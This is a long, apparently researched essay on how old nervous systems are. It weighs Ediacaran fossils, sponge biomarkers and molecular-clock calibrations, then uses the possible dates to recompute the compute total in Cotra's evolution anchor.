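*Haootia quadriformis*, from Newfoundland, may preserve the oldest known muscle. Liu, Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Haootia quadriformis n. gen., n. sp., interpreted as a muscular cnidarian impression*, dated it to about 560 Ma. The fossil is a mould of twisted bundles of fibres in a four-sided arrangement, which extend into branching arms at the corners. It looks very different from most large fossils of that age, which resemble fronds. The team interpreted the bundles as muscle and the animal as a cnidarian.

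*Haootia* resembles living staurozoans, or stalked jellyfish, which live attached to a surface as adults. But *A crown-group cnidarian from the Ediacaran of Charnwood Forest, UK* (2022) notes that researchers disagree about how the fibres run, and that the published arrangement would not have let the animal feed as living staurozoans do.

*The Palaeobiology of Two Crown Group Cnidarians* (2024) responds with a study of the original specimen and several new fossils. It reinterprets *Haootia* as an eight-armed staurozoan and describes a four-armed relative, *Mamsetia manunis*, whose muscles have a different layout. Finding a second animal with fibres in a consistent but different pattern makes it less likely that the fibres in *Haootia* are an artefact of preservation.

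The age of *Haootia* is somewhat uncertain. The 2024 study dates both animals to about 565 Ma, slightly older than the original estimate for *Haootia*. But *Haootia* comes from the Fermeuse Formation, and *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland* (McIlroy, 2026) gives an age of about 551 Ma for another site in that formation. The two dates don't necessarily conflict, because different parts of a rock formation can differ in age by millions of years, but they make it unwise to base a minimum age for neurons on *Haootia* alone.

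*Auroralumina attenboroughii* gives a safer minimum date for neurons. The Charnwood Forest paper dates this fossil from central England to 557–562 Ma. It shows two branching polyps in a stiff, many-sided skeleton, with simple, densely packed tentacles. Some of its features suggest early medusozoans, the branch of cnidarians that includes jellyfish, and others are more typical of corals and sea anemones. The paper's analysis places *Auroralumina* on the medusozoan stem, which makes it the oldest crown-group cnidarian in that study. If so, the jellyfish and coral branches had already separated. Their common ancestor had neurons, so neurons are older than 557 Ma even though no trace of them survives in the fossil. Moving *Auroralumina* to the cnidarian stem would not change that minimum.

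### Crawlers and grazers

A mark counts as a trace fossil only if it records an organism's behaviour and reflects something of its anatomy. The marks left by an empty shell bouncing along the sea floor don't qualify, because they record only the current. Many claims of very old trails have failed because the marks didn't meet this standard or because the rocks were younger than claimed. In 2012, for example, a team reported burrows from Uruguay that were more than 585 million years old, but critics argued that the rocks were Permian, which would make the burrows less than 300 million years old.

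The oldest examples Budd accepts are from Mistaken Point in Newfoundland, at about 565 Ma. He calls the case for them relatively convincing. Gently winding trails appear in the White Sea region of Russia from about 560 Ma. They are at most a few millimetres wide, and some have low banks on either side, which show that the animal pushed through the sediment. A cell carried by a current could not have done this.

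*Ikaria wariootia*, from South Australia, is a good candidate for the maker of some of these trails. It was oval, a few millimetres long and wider at one end, and its fossils occur in the same rocks as trails of matching width. Ridges in the trails suggest that the animal moved by contracting its body in waves, as an earthworm does. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) treats the trails of *Ikaria* as some of the earliest evidence of bilaterians, at about 560–555 Ma. But nobody has found a specimen at the end of its own trail, so the link depends on size, shape and location.

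*Kimberella*, from about 555 Ma in the White Sea region, had a more elaborate body. Its fossils often occur near fans of scratches, which suggests that it scraped food from the microbial mats that covered the sea floor. Some palaeontologists compare it to a mollusc that feeds with a rasping tongue. Budd doubts this, though he accepts that *Kimberella* was an animal, perhaps a bilaterian. Molluscs are a branch deep within the bilaterians, so if *Kimberella* was a mollusc, bilaterians had already diversified by 555 Ma and probably had many kinds of nervous system. A more primitive bilaterian would still imply neurons, but much less earlier evolution of nervous systems. Lole Durbin and colleagues also cite a recent find in north-western Canada that may extend the range of *Kimberella* back to about 564 Ma.

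*Dickinsonia* fossils suggest an animal that moved and fed, but they give little evidence of neurons. *Dickinsonia* was a flat, ribbed oval that could grow to more than a metre long, and it lived in the White Sea region and South Australia at about the same time as *Kimberella*. In 2018, Ilya Bobrovskiy and colleagues found that organic films on White Sea specimens contained mostly the remains of cholesterol, which suggests that it was an animal. Series of faint oval impressions suggest that it settled on a microbial mat, digested the surface beneath it and moved on. Living placozoans graze in much the same way and have no neurons, and some researchers have proposed that *Dickinsonia* was related to them.

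Evans, Droser and Erwin (2021), in *Developmental processes in Ediacara macrofossils*, list traits in fossils of this age that genes would have controlled, such as a consistent front and back, and look up the genes behind similar traits in living animals. They conclude that some of the fossil animals probably had the genetic pathways for muscles and a nervous system. This is reasonable for animals that moved in a controlled way, but such genes are imperfect evidence of neurons because many of the genes that neurons use are older than neurons. The team found no sign of a head with concentrated sense organs, so the fossils fit a nerve net better than a brain.

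By the end of the Ediacaran, the evidence for bilaterians no longer depends on unusual animals such as *Kimberella*. *Himatiichnus mangano igen. et isp. nov., a scalidophoran trace fossil* (2024) reports probing marks from Namibia whose surface pattern matches the ringed bodies of priapulids and their extinct relatives. *Cambrian carbonaceous protoconodonts and the early fossil record of the Chaetognatha* (2025) identifies small spines from the late Ediacaran as the first recognisably bilaterian body remains, which implies more caution about classing *Kimberella* as a bilaterian. *Advent of three-dimensional sediment exploration reveals Ediacaran-Cambrian ecosystem transition* (2025) describes how burrows began to branch and extend downwards around the start of the Cambrian.

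Budd warns against reading this sequence as a record of improving nervous systems, since animals may have stayed near the surface only because the mud below had no oxygen. When animals colonised lakes much later, their first burrows were also fairly simple, even though their marine ancestors had long made complex ones.

### Ctenophores before the Cambrian

Ediacaran ctenophore fossils would be especially useful if ctenophores were the first animals to branch off. The older candidate is *Eoandromeda*, which had eight spiral arms and structures that some researchers interpret as comb rows. Parry and colleagues note that others reject this interpretation.

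The newer fossil, McIlroy's *Edrathina obditchia*, was described in September 2026. It had a broad disc that held it to the sea floor, a cone-shaped body and at least six stiff, feathery limbs. It looks nothing like a living comb jelly but resembles the dinomischids, Cambrian animals that also lived attached to the sea floor. In *Cambrian Sessile, Suspension Feeding Stem-Group Ctenophores and Evolution of the Comb Jelly*, Zhao, Vinther and colleagues interpret animals of this kind as early members of the ctenophore stem.

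The argument therefore depends on what the dinomischids were. Parry and colleagues grouped them with ctenophores when using anatomy alone. When the team fixed the order of the main animal branches, for example by making ctenophores branch first, the dinomischids moved to the cnidarian stem, with weaker statistical support. If they do belong there, *Edrathina* could too.

*Edrathina* is younger than *Auroralumina*, so neither position would give neurons an earlier minimum date. If *Edrathina* is a stem ctenophore, it would not show that ctenophores had neurons by 551 Ma, because neurons might have evolved later along that long stem.

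### Sponges and their chemical traces

Sponges have no neurons, so a fossil sponge can date only nearby branches of the animal tree. It gives a minimum age for neurons only if ctenophores branched off first and neurons evolved once, because in that case neurons existed before the sponge lineage split off.

The most extreme claim comes from Elizabeth Turner, a Canadian geologist. In *Nature* in 2021, she described networks of tiny branching tubes in reefs about 890 million years old in north-western Canada. She compared them with the mesh that forms when a sponge with a skeleton of tough protein fibres, like a bath sponge, decays inside hardening rock. The tubes do resemble that mesh, but they have few other features that would identify them as sponges, and critics argue that microbes or mineral growth could produce a similar pattern. If they are sponges, they are more than 300 million years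 older than the next accepted animal fossils. Lole Durbin and colleagues treat several younger deposits, about 830 to 750 million years old, as containing no recognisable animals. Turner's structures may be sponges, but they are too uncertain to use for setting a minimum age.

Chemical traces are more persuasive. Cells stiffen their membranes with sterols, a family of molecules that includes cholesterol. After burial, sterols lose their oxygen and become steranes, which can survive in rock for hundreds of millions of years. Some living demosponges, the largest class of sponges, make unusual sterols with 30 carbon atoms. The matching steranes, especially 24-isopropylcholestane, occur in late Cryogenian rocks, which are about 650 million years old.

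The main objection is that these compounds may not have come from sponges. Algae and other single-celled organisms can make small amounts of them, and so can chemical changes after burial. Lole Durbin and colleagues think the amounts and variety in the rocks now favour sponges. They cite a 2025 study that found related steranes with 31 carbon atoms, in proportions close to those in living demosponges. Another source is a less likely explanation for the whole mixture than it would be for a single unusual molecule.

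The new sponge order Vilesida adds to this evidence. *New marine sponges provide clues about animal evolution* (Gunnarsson, 2025) announced it for Uppsala University in December. Genetic data united species that biologists had previously placed in three other orders. According to a summary from IEO, Spain's oceanographic institute, all the species that the team analysed use sterols with the 24-isopropyl side chain as their main membrane sterols, which no other group of complex-celled organisms is known to do. Some living sponges are therefore an abundant source of these sterols, whereas the alternative sources mostly produce traces.

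But Vilesida is only one order of demosponges. If its sterols explain the molecule found in Cryogenian rocks, either its lineage was already separate by 650 Ma, or older demosponges made the same compounds and most of their descendants stopped making them. An extinct group could also have evolved the chemistry independently. Vilesida therefore strengthens the link between the molecule and sponges, but it doesn't show which sponges, if any, lived in the Cryogenian.

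Body fossils are much younger. In 2024, a team announced *Helicolocellus*, a crown-group sponge from southern China that is about 550 million years old. NIGPAS's *Fossil Discovery Reveals Early Evolution of Sponges* (2025), from the Chinese institute behind the find, describes a 160-million-year gap between the estimated origin of sponges at about 700 Ma and their first definite fossils in the Cambrian. *Helicolocellus* closes only about 10 million years of that gap, but it suggests a reason for the rest. University of Cambridge's *The discovery, published in Nature, opens a new window* reports the team's proposal that the earliest sponges had no mineral skeletons and so would rarely have fossilised.

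However, a lack of mineral skeletons doesn't prove that sponges are very old. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* also concludes that early sponges had soft skeletons and that mineral ones evolved several times, but it places the origin of sponges in the early Ediacaran. If that date is right, the Cryogenian steranes must have come from something other than sponges.

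### The youngest date the fossils allow

The minimum age for neurons depends on which fossils one accepts:

| Evidence accepted | Neurons existed by |
|---|---|
| Only impressions or remains of nerves | 535 Ma |
| *Auroralumina* as a cnidarian | 557 Ma |
| The oldest possible *Kimberella* as a bilaterian | About 564 Ma |
| *Haootia* and *Mamsetia* as cnidarians, with the 2024 date | About 565 Ma |
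| Cryogenian steranes as sponges, if ctenophores branched first and neurons evolved once | About 650 Ma |

The best minimum age for nervous systems is about 560 Ma. It relies mainly on *Auroralumina*, whose youngest possible age is 557 Ma. The White Sea trails and *Kimberella* are different evidence for almost the same date, so the minimum would barely change if *Auroralumina* turned out not to be a cnidarian. Cotra's date of 600 Ma is compatible with this minimum.

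The oldest definite animal fossils, at about 574 Ma, don't make the minimum age any older. Lole Durbin and colleagues give *Fractofusus*, from Newfoundland, as an early example of the larger group that contains cnidarians and bilaterians. Its body was made of branches that repeated at smaller and smaller scales, with no sign of a mouth or muscles. It may belong to the part of that group's stem that came before neurons evolved.

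The oldest known fossil of a lineage gives only its minimum age, because the lineage may have existed for a very long time before that. New lineages start out rare, and we have a fossil only if sediment buried the organism under the right conditions, the rock survived and somebody found it. Nematodes, the worms on which Cotra based her estimate of computation, have an especially poor marine fossil record. Lole Durbin and colleagues report that the oldest nematode fossils come from the Rhynie Chert in Scotland, a land deposit about 407 million years old. Arthropods, which belong to a related lineage, were already common by 518 million years ago, so the nematode lineage must be at least 100 million years older than its first known fossil.

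### Are the missing fossils evidence?

Budd argues that animals and their nervous systems probably evolved in the second half of the Ediacaran, as the fossil record suggests. He finds it wildly implausible that animals diversified for a very long time without leaving any trace. Brains help animals find food, coordinate movement and reproduce, and he doubts that microscopic animals drifting in the water would have faced enough of these challenges to evolve complex brains. He thinks complex nervous systems evolved in fairly large animals that already did complicated things, and such animals should have left fossils of their bodies or trails.

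How much weight the absence of fossils deserves depends on the size of the first animals with neurons. Suppose ten deposits each had an independent 50% chance of preserving a recognisable trace of a large crawling animal. The chance that all ten would miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For a tiny soft animal with a 10% chance in each deposit, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Finding nothing would therefore almost rule out the large animal but would be only weak evidence against the small one. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are very hard to estimate, but Lole Durbin and colleagues give good reasons to think they were low for the earliest animals. The oceans probably had little oxygen or food, which would have favoured small, thin bodies.

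The same team found a way to test the argument from absence. The Weng'an deposit in southern China is about 587 to 574 million years old. It contains more than 50 species of microscopic fossils preserved in phosphate but no definite animals, whereas Cambrian phosphate deposits contain animal embryos. Some researchers therefore concluded that bilaterians, and perhaps all animals, had not evolved when the Weng'an rocks formed.

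Lole Durbin and colleagues compared Weng'an with the Kheseen deposit in Mongolia. The two formed in similar settings, share at least ten species, and preserve surface ridges less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Neither has any definite animals. Kheseen is less than 550 million years old, and probably between 534 and 526 million. Animals were already flourishing elsewhere by then, so something else must explain their absence from Kheseen. Perhaps the water was unsuitable, or the process that preserved single cells so well failed to preserve animals. Either could also explain why Weng'an has no definite animals.

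Carbon films raise the same problem. The Lantian deposit in southern China, about 602 million years old, preserves seaweeds but no definite animals. The Miaohe deposit, also in southern China, looks similar and is about 551 million years old. Yet the Jiangchuan deposit, from roughly the same time and region as Miaohe, contains both algae and bilaterians. A deposit full of seaweed can therefore lack animal fossils even when animals lived nearby.

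Preservation also varied by time and place. *The terminal Ediacaran Tongshan Lagerstätte from South China* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that preservation like that of the Burgess Shale is uncommon in the Ediacaran, and the new site it describes dates only from the last few million years of that period. *Secrets of Earth's Oldest Animals Preserved by Ancient Underwater Canyons, Study Finds* (McLendon, 2026) reports on research that links some of the best Ediacaran fossils to ancient submarine canyons. If the best records come from a few unusual settings, animals that lived elsewhere could easily be missing.

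This is strong evidence that a single Ediacaran deposit can't show that animals had not yet evolved. It is weaker evidence against Budd's broader argument, which draws on the whole record and mainly concerns large, active animals. Nobody has found a convincing trail older than about 565 Ma, even though trails can survive where soft bodies don't. Large burrowing animals are therefore unlikely to have existed long before then, but millimetre-sized animals with nerve nets could have lived in the water or on microbial mats without leaving a recognisable mark.

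To show that animals had not yet evolved, Lole Durbin and colleagues want several deposits of similar age from different parts of the world. Each should come from a place where animals could have lived and soft tissues could have fossilised, yet contain no animal bodies, trails or chemical traces, not even disputed ones. No set of deposits fully meets this standard. The closest are between about 850 and 730 million years old and include sites in Australia, Svalbard, Canada and the United States. Researchers who date lineages from genes usually treat a maximum age for a lineage as 97.5% certain. The team suggests 70% for a maximum based on these rocks, which leaves a 30% chance that animals are older. For 97.5% confidence, they would set the maximum at about 2,300 million years ago, before which the air had too little oxygen for any animal to survive.

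## What do molecular clocks say?

Fossils show that cnidarians and bilaterians had separated by about 560 Ma, so neurons must be at least that old. To find out how much older, biologists use molecular clocks, which date the split between two lineages from differences in their genes. Recent clock studies put the cnidarian–bilaterian split anywhere between about 580 and 840 Ma. The range is so wide mainly because researchers calibrate the clocks with fossils and disagree about how to interpret them.

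### A worked example

Take a protein with 1,000 amino acids. Fossils show that species A and B split 300 million years ago, and their versions of the protein differ at 259 positions. Species C and D have no useful fossils, and their versions differ at 451. Dating the split between C and D takes three steps:

1. Allow for hidden changes. Some positions have changed more than once, and the repeat changes don't show up as extra differences. If changes fall at random, the average number per position is −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of positions that differ. This gives 0.30 for A and B, and 0.60 for C and D.
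2. Find the rate. A and B have each evolved for 300 million years since they split, which makes 600 million years in total. Dividing 0.30 by 600 million gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ changes per position per year.
3. Apply the rate to the other pair. At 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ changes per year, 0.60 changes take 1.2 billion years. Half of that time belongs to each lineage, so C and D split 600 million years ago.

Skipping the first step would give about 520 million years, because older splits have more hidden changes.

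The rate in the example is realistic. *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals* (dos Reis, Thawornwattana and colleagues, 2015) used it as a starting guess for 203 proteins. It came from comparing *Hydra* with a sea urchin and assuming that the two lineages split about 636 Ma. Fitting a model to the whole animal tree then gave an estimate of nearly 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the rate at its base. Any error in the rate directly affects the date, and at this new rate C and D would have split only about 340 million years ago.

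### Rates that vary

The example assumes that all four species evolve at the same rate, which biologists call a strict clock. Real lineages evolve at different rates, partly because they differ in how well their cells repair DNA and in population size. Dos Reis and colleagues estimate that after 500 million years, the rates of lineages that started with the same rate could differ about a hundredfold.

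Most researchers now use relaxed clocks, which let each branch of the tree have its own rate, but they still have to assume something about how rates change. In an autocorrelated model, a new branch usually has a rate close to that of the branch it came from, while in an independent model the two rates are unrelated. Using the same proteins and fossils, dos Reis and colleagues dated crown animals, meaning the last common ancestor of all living animals, to 764–650 Ma under the autocorrelated model and 833–681 Ma under the independent one.

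Relaxing the clock makes fossils more important. Sequences can be used to estimate only the amount of change along a branch, which is the rate multiplied by the time. A branch with 0.1 changes per position could represent 100 million years at 10⁻⁹ changes per year, or 50 million years at twice that rate. Adding more genes would make the 0.1 more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these histories is correct. Researchers need dated fossils at many points on the tree to estimate the rates on nearby branches.

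### Why fossils enter as ranges

Researchers give the software an age range for each split they calibrate, because a fossil doesn't date a split exactly. The minimum comes from the oldest fossil they accept. The maximum usually comes from well-preserved deposits that lack the group, and most studies treat it as soft, with a 2.5% chance that the split is older. The software then searches for combinations of dates and rates that fit both the sequences and the ranges.

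The choice of minimum age makes little difference to the estimated dates for the earliest animals. Dos Reis and colleagues used *Kimberella*, at 553 Ma, as the minimum for several early splits. When they replaced it with a Cambrian mollusc about 20 million years younger, the dates barely changed.

The maximum matters much more. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (2024), Carlisle, Yin and colleagues got far younger dates than most earlier studies, using similar clock models but new maxima. They set a maximum of 609 Ma for crown animals, from the Lantian deposit, and 591 Ma for both the cnidarian–bilaterian split and crown bilaterians, from the Weng'an deposit. They say looser calibrations would "without question" have given older dates.

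Lole Durbin and colleagues tested this by changing the maximum age allowed for crown animals while keeping the minimum ages the same. Moving the maximum by 240 million years moved the estimated age of crown animals by 200 million years, the cnidarian–bilaterian split by 165 million and crown bilaterians by 120 million. The margin of error on the age of crown animals shrank as the maximum got younger, from about ±94 million years to ±3 million. A narrow interval from a clock can therefore reflect a strict assumption about fossils rather than precise information in the genes.

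The table compares these results with two other studies. *RelTime Rates Collapse to a Strict Clock* (Lozano-Fernandez, dos Reis and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed sequences from an influential 2011 study by Douglas Erwin and colleagues. *On the origin of animals and placental mammals* (Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2015 data with a better way to choose between models. All dates are in Ma.

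| Study | Main limit on the age of animals | Crown animals | Cnidarian–bilaterian split | Crown bilaterians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dos Reis and colleagues | 833 | 833–650 | 746–626 | 688–596 |
| Lozano-Fernandez and colleagues | Split from fungi at roughly 1,000 | 853–721 | 765–659 | 716–637 |
| Carlisle and colleagues | 609 | 613–593 | 591–578 | 582–569 |
| Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues | 833 | 745–658 | Not reported | Not reported |
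| Lole Durbin and colleagues, younger maximum | 751 | 773–719 | 735–683 | 693–642 |
| Lole Durbin and colleagues, older maximum | 830 | 844–737 | 793–697 | 734–651 |
| Lole Durbin and colleagues, very old maximum | 1,000 or 2,300 | 904–724 | 839–689 | 760–650 |

The studies date Eumetazoa, the group that contains cnidarians and bilaterians. If a study also includes placozoans or ctenophores in that group, the cnidarian–bilaterian split could be slightly younger than the date in the table.

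### What the genes add

Carlisle's team tested how much the sequences affected its result by running the analysis without them. In one version, the calibrations alone dated crown animals to 610–588 Ma, and adding the sequences narrowed this to 599–590 Ma. The sequences had some effect, but they could only refine the date within a range that the fossils had already made very narrow.

The last row of the table shows the result with a wide window. Lole Durbin and colleagues got almost the same dates whether they set the maximum at 1,000 Ma or 2,300 Ma. If the maximum alone controlled the result, raising it by 1.3 billion years would have produced much older dates. The sequences, together with younger splits that have better fossils, must therefore limit how old animals can be. This is good evidence that animals originated less than a billion years ago. Lole Durbin and colleagues favour about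 800–700 Ma, though they have only moderate confidence in the rocks behind that range.

The disputed position of ctenophores hardly affects the molecular clock dates. Carlisle and colleagues dated crown animals to 616–595 Ma with ctenophores as the first branch and 610–592 Ma with sponges first. The position of ctenophores still matters for dating neurons, because it helps determine which split neurons evolved before.

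Philip Donoghue, a palaeobiologist at the University of Bristol, co-wrote every study in the table except the one by Lole Durbin's team, so the table is not a contest between rival laboratories. Dresow and Valde (2026), in *Beyond "Rocks versus Clocks"*, attribute the difference between the studies to a change of aim. Earlier studies chose maximum ages old enough to allow for disputed fossils and chemical traces. Carlisle and colleagues wanted a best estimate, so they excluded the claims they judged to be probably wrong.

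That is a reasonable approach if the judgements are right. But the comparison with the Kheseen deposit undermines using Weng'an as a maximum age. The case that sponges made certain chemicals found in Cryogenian rocks has also improved since 2024. If they did, crown animals are older than about 650 Ma under either branching order, and the dates from Carlisle's team are too young.

### The gap between clocks and fossils

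Even a perfect clock should give an older date than the fossils. When one population splits into two, the descendants look alike at first. They have to evolve recognisable differences, and then one of them has to leave a fossil that somebody finds. On the timescale from Carlisle and colleagues, this delay lasted at least 19 million years for crown animals.

Older fossils of a related group can prove that part of a group's fossil record is missing, as they do for nematodes. Carlisle and colleagues give another example from the two main branches of bilaterians, the protostomes (which include insects and molluscs) and the deuterostomes (which include vertebrates). The earliest deuterostome fossils are about 40 million years younger than the clock date for the group, and older protostome fossils account for half of that gap.

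The older clocks require a much longer gap. *Early metazoan life* (2015) estimates that 150–200 million years of early animal history are missing from the fossil record, including much of the early evolution of nervous systems. *Diversification dynamics of total-, stem-, and crown-groups* notes that clocks also date the origins of modern mammals, birds and flowering plants to well before their first fossils. Biologists explain these gaps in two main ways.

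One explanation for the missing fossils is that early animals were small, soft and perhaps rare. Dos Reis and colleagues add that erosion and the movement of continents destroyed many of the older rocks around the start of the Cambrian. They acknowledge the objection that some Ediacaran rocks do preserve delicate organisms, and they call the length of the missing history surprising. The Kheseen deposit has since weakened that objection.

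*Moving and sensing without input and output* points out that if lineages with nervous systems split in the Cryogenian, nervous systems existed for tens of millions of years without leaving any fossil evidence. It also mentions an alternative, that the lineages split early but evolved neurons separately and much later. That could be true of ctenophores, but it is much less plausible for cnidarians and bilaterians, whose neurons almost certainly have a common origin.

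*Early metazoan life* offers a more plausible compromise, in which the first animals were simple and several groups of bilaterians separately evolved complex nervous systems much later, at about the time large animals appear as fossils. A Cryogenian animal could then have had a nerve net but no brain. The evolution anchor starts with nerve nets, so it would still include a long history of such animals.

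The other explanation is that the clocks overestimate ages. Budd, who thinks animals evolved relatively late, has developed this argument with Richard Mann. They suggest that groups that become extremely diverse, such as arthropods, probably evolved unusually fast at the start. If their genes also changed faster than the clock model allows for, the model would treat a short burst of rapid change as a long period of ordinary change.

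Budd and Mann also argue that the clocks are too flexible to count as evidence. They reanalysed the data from dos Reis and colleagues with a maximum age of 580 Ma for crown animals instead of 833 Ma, and the clock gave a date younger than 580 Ma. They also found that the ages of splits estimated with the sequences correlated strongly with those implied by the calibrations alone. They concluded that the sequences provide little information about when animals originated.

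Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, who include dos Reis, reply that a clock will always return a date within a hard limit, so the date should be judged by how well it fits the genes. With the 580 Ma limit, the estimate was 580–578 Ma, right at the oldest age allowed. To compare the two limits, they calculated a marginal likelihood for each. This is the probability of the sequences averaged over all the dates and rates that a model allows, weighted by how probable those dates and rates were assumed to be beforehand. Under the autocorrelated rate model, its natural logarithm was −674.7 with the 833 Ma limit and −720.2 with the 580 Ma limit. The difference of 45.5 means the sequences are about 6 × 10¹⁹ times more probable under the older limit.

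The correlation also has a simple explanation. An ancestor must be older than its descendants, so the ages of successive splits rise in the same order before and after researchers add the sequences. The two sets of dates will therefore correlate even if the sequences change them a great deal.

The same test favoured autocorrelated rates over independent ones by a factor of about 10¹⁰, which is useful because the choice of rate model accounted for much of the uncertainty in 2015. Under the preferred model, crown animals date to 688 Ma (interval 745–658 Ma). This is far enough below the 833 Ma limit to suggest that the limit isn't determining the date.

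The reply convincingly answers the claim that the sequences are uninformative. It is less conclusive about early bursts of evolution, because both models that Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues compared treat extreme changes in rate as unlikely. If the genes of the first animals did change very fast, the test would penalise the correct history, though the team argues that biology constrains how fast genes can change. The team compared limits of 833 and 580 Ma, but not the 609 Ma used by Carlisle and colleagues, so the enormous factor doesn't apply to the Carlisle result. Still, the team's interval for crown animals is entirely older than the Carlisle interval.

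Mammals provide a partial check, because their fossil record is much better. Early clocks dated both the first placental mammals and many modern orders to deep in the Cretaceous, long before most of their fossils. Newer clocks place the origin of the orders after the mass extinction 66 million years ago, in line with the fossils, but still date the common ancestor of placentals to about 80 million years ago. If that ancestor had lived after the extinction, a lot of genetic change would have had to happen in very little time, and critics of the idea have compared the necessary rate to that of a virus. Relaxed clocks can therefore agree with fossils when the genetic data allow it, which makes it less likely that they overestimate all ages.

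The older dates for animals currently have better support. They fit the sequences without assuming unusually fast early evolution, and they don't depend on the Lantian and Weng'an deposits. The case for them would weaken considerably if researchers found independent evidence that genes changed several times faster in the first animals than in their descendants.

### Where "a billion years" came from

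The billion-year figure was a mainstream clock result in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Dresow and Valde, the palaeontologist Bruce Runnegar published the first clock study of animal origins in 1982. He used haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, to date the first major splits among animals to about a billion years ago.

The result got much more attention in 1996, when Gregory Wray, Jeffrey Levinton and Leo Shapiro repeated the exercise with several genes. They measured the rate of change in vertebrates, which have good fossils, and applied it to the split between protostomes and deuterostomes. The average estimate for the split was 1.0–1.2 billion years ago, but haemoglobin gave about 1.6 billion and cytochrome oxidase, a protein involved in producing energy, gave 800 million. A twofold difference in the dates for one event strongly suggests that a single rate doesn't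 fit every gene or lineage.

Later studies used more data and got similar ages. *Evolutionary sequence analysis of complete eukaryote genomes* dates the origin of animals to about 900–1,100 Ma. Its largest comparison, of 753 proteins, puts the split between vertebrates and arthropods at about 1,100 Ma. *A molecular timescale of eukaryote evolution* gives 976 Ma for the same split and 1,298 Ma for the one between cnidarians and bilaterians, although the second figure comes from only 26 proteins. More data reduce random error, but they can't correct a rate that is too slow for these lineages. If the true rate is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and researchers use 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, they will date a split at 600 Ma to 1,080 Ma however many genes they sequence.

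Relaxed clocks gave younger dates, but researchers using RelTime, a program designed to analyse large datasets quickly, again dated animals to more than a billion years ago. They blamed the younger dates on faulty fossil calibrations. Lozano-Fernandez and colleagues instead traced the disagreement to RelTime itself. It let rates vary near the tips of the tree but gave all the deepest branches the same rate, so it worked as a strict clock in the part of the tree that matters most for dating the origin of animals.

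The supporters of RelTime had also run a conventional relaxed clock, which seemed to allow a similarly old date. They had tried to leave the age of the animal–fungus split open by giving it a broad range with an average of 1,000 Ma. But the software discards any combination of dates in which an ancestor is younger than its descendants, and this raised the average to 2,810 Ma and left the range with an upper end of 6,046 Ma, before the Solar System existed. With these settings, the clock dated crown animals to 1,349–922 Ma, whereas the same sequences gave 853–721 Ma with the calibrations from Erwin's team.

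The split between animals and their single-celled relatives happened much earlier, and a billion years is still a plausible age for it. Lozano-Fernandez and colleagues date the animal–fungus split to about 986 Ma (interval 1,134–858 Ma). Choanoflagellates are closer to animals than fungi are, so they must have split off later, between 986 Ma and the analysis's date of 778 Ma for crown animals. These dates are loose, because the calibrations alone already put the animal–fungus split at 1,235–841 Ma. Someone who takes the age of the animal lineage from such a study could easily date the first neurons to "nearly a billion years" ago. Rounding Cotra's 600 million years to the nearest power of ten also gives a billion.

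### From the age of animals to the age of neurons

If relaxed clocks are even roughly right, Cotra's 600 million years is much too young for the event she chose, the split between animals and other eukaryotes. On Carlisle and colleagues' timescale, the last common ancestor of all living animals lived at about that time, so the split between animals and choanoflagellates must be older.

TimeTree, where she found the date, is convenient for looking up published estimates but can't resolve a dispute about calibrations. TimeTree's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its "confidence intervals" show how much the published studies differ, not the margin of error of any single clock. They also can't show which studies chose better fossils. Combining the studies can produce a date that none of them supports. For example, the midpoint of the estimates from Carlisle and colleagues for crown animals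 is about 603 Ma, and the average from Lozano-Fernandez and colleagues is 778 Ma. The mean of the two, about 690 Ma, lies outside both studies' intervals.

For neurons, the ages of the splits matter only in combination with the two disputes about ctenophores. The first row of the table applies if ctenophores branched off first and neurons had a single origin, and the second row covers the other three combinations. The dates are approximate and come from one older and one younger timescale:

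| When neurons arose in the human lineage | Lozano-Fernandez and colleagues | Carlisle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| On the animal stem | After 986 Ma, before 778 Ma | Before about 600 Ma |
| Between crown animals and the cnidarian–bilaterian split | 778–701 Ma | 613–578 Ma |

Inferring the age of neurons from the age of animals, as Cotra did, could therefore make neurons seem much too old. On the older timescale, neurons could have evolved up to about 285 million years after animals split from fungi. But the date she used, 600 Ma, is much too recent for the split she named, which largely offsets this error. On the younger timescale, 600 Ma is a reasonable date for the first neurons. On the older one, it is about 100 million years too recent, because cnidarians and bilaterians had already inherited neurons by 701 Ma.

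## How far does the start date move the compute figure?

If Cotra's other inputs stay the same, every start date consistent with the fossils and molecular clocks gives an evolution anchor between about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ and 3.2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The oldest date gives less than twice the total of the youngest. Cotra also assumes that the earliest animals with neurons did as much computation as today's animals. They probably did much less, which would make the difference between the dates even smaller.

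### Dates and totals

The two possible first branches and the two views of neuron origins make four cases. The two cases with independent origins have the same dates, so the table combines them. It dates each case on the younger timescale from Carlisle and colleagues and on the older one from Lozano-Fernandez and colleagues.

| Case | Younger timescale | Older timescale | Total at 10²⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
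| Ctenophores first, single origin | 600 Ma or earlier | 986–778 Ma | 1.9–3.1 × 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Sponges first, single origin | About 600 Ma | About 778 Ma | 1.9–2.5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Independent origins | 613–578 Ma | 778–701 Ma | 1.8–2.5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP |

These are central estimates, and the clocks' margins of error are tens of millions of years on either side. In most rows, the total depends more on the choice of clock than on where the neuron is placed on the tree. The exception is the older timescale's animal stem, which lasted about 200 million years.

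For round dates, the calculation is the number of years, times 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, times 10²⁵ FLOP/s:

| Start date | Seconds | Total | A reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 Ma | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | Only fossil nerves count as evidence |
| 600 Ma | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | The younger clock, or Cotra's TimeTree figure |
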